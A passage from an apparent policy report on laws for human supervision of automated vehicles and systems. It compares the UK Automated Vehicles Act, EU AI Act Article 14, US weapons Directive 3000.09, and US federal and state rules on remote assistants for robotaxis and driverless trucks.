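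The car may warn this person to take over. The authorities can approve such a car only if the warning allows enough time to prepare and the car deals safely with a person who doesn't respond. Once that time runs out, the person can again be liable for the driving. Because the Act doesn't rely on people to watch a car for hours, the evidence it needs is not about whether they can, but about takeovers, including how long slower drivers need.

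The Act is less help to someone using a level 2 system such as Ford's BlueCruise, who is still legally the driver, with full responsibility and no immunity. British ministers have said they plan to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

| Rules | What the supervisor has to do | What the maker or employer has to do | Evidence that the supervisor can succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
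| Article 14, EU AI Act | Oversee the system, with the training and authority the employer provides | Design for effective oversight; appoint competent people | Providers must document oversight measures, but no set standard for catching errors |
| Directive 3000.09, United States | Use the weapon with care and within the laws of war | Test the weapon realistically; provide training and clear controls | Partial: realistic tests, but no minimum rate for catching false targets |
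| Automated Vehicles Act 2024, United Kingdom | Take over when the car asks | Answer for how the car drives itself | For takeovers: enough warning, and a car that copes if nobody responds |

### Remote assistance

Lawmakers have only begun to write rules for the staff who advise driverless vehicles. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced in March that he would "soon" introduce a bill setting standards for where remote assistants work, how qualified they are and how long signals may take to reach them. The bill would also require companies to report on their operations. Markey doesn't appear to have introduced it yet.

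Senator Edward J. Markey's investigation found that Waymo was the only one of seven companies with assistants overseas, in the Philippines. Waymo was also the only one where a substantial share of assistants had no US driving licence.

A bill on driverless trucks, the BUILD America 250 Act, got further in Congress. A House committee approved it by 62 votes to 2, but the title of Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, overstates the bill's progress. Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, writes that the full House never voted on it and is unlikely to do so before the new Congress in January. The Democrat who expects to lead the committee in that Congress wants to use the bill as a starting point.

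The bill places the main burden of proof on the manufacturer, which would have to show in a documented safety case that its truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. Remote staff who do part of the driving, or stand ready to take over, would need the proper truck licence and would have to work in the United States. Time they spend monitoring a truck would count towards the legal limit of 11 driving hours in a shift. That limit may suit a person at the wheel, but it is long for someone watching a screen, given that Mackworth's volunteers missed markedly more signals after half an hour.

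Peters and colleagues also describe an advisory committee that would recommend how many trucks one person may be responsible for "without reducing the level of public safety". This is close to what Green wants, because the committee would need evidence of how supervisors perform with different numbers of trucks to recommend a sensible limit.

California already has a law that takes effect in July 2028. CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) summarises its main requirements. Companies must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they run at once, and must send a local technician after a crash or when emergency officials ask for one. If a failure affects the whole fleet and may create a hazard, they must immediately tell the affected cities where the cars are.

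These provisions address much of what went wrong during San Francisco's blackout, and they penalize companies instead of their remote staff. SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks emergency services for more than 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician. But communications capacity doesn't guarantee that anyone is free to answer, which was the problem in the blackout.

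The California law also requires remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a licence valid in the state. This requirement may not affect Waymo's staff in the Philippines, because the law distinguishes remote drivers from remote assistants and Waymo says it has no remote drivers.

Washington, DC, considered a more direct limit. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a November draft that would have let a city agency set the ratio of remote operators to vehicles and limit operators' hours. *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026) reports that the bill stalled in committee within a week amid disputes over jobs and public safety.

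Rules about licences and location are easy to enforce, but they don't show whether staff give good advice. The assistant who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin was working in the United States, in a job that requires a driving licence. A regulator could learn more by having assistants judge recorded scenes of school buses, some in poor light, and counting the wrong answers. California will collect quarterly figures on matters such as crashes, obstructions and how quickly technicians arrive, but not on mistakes by remote assistants.
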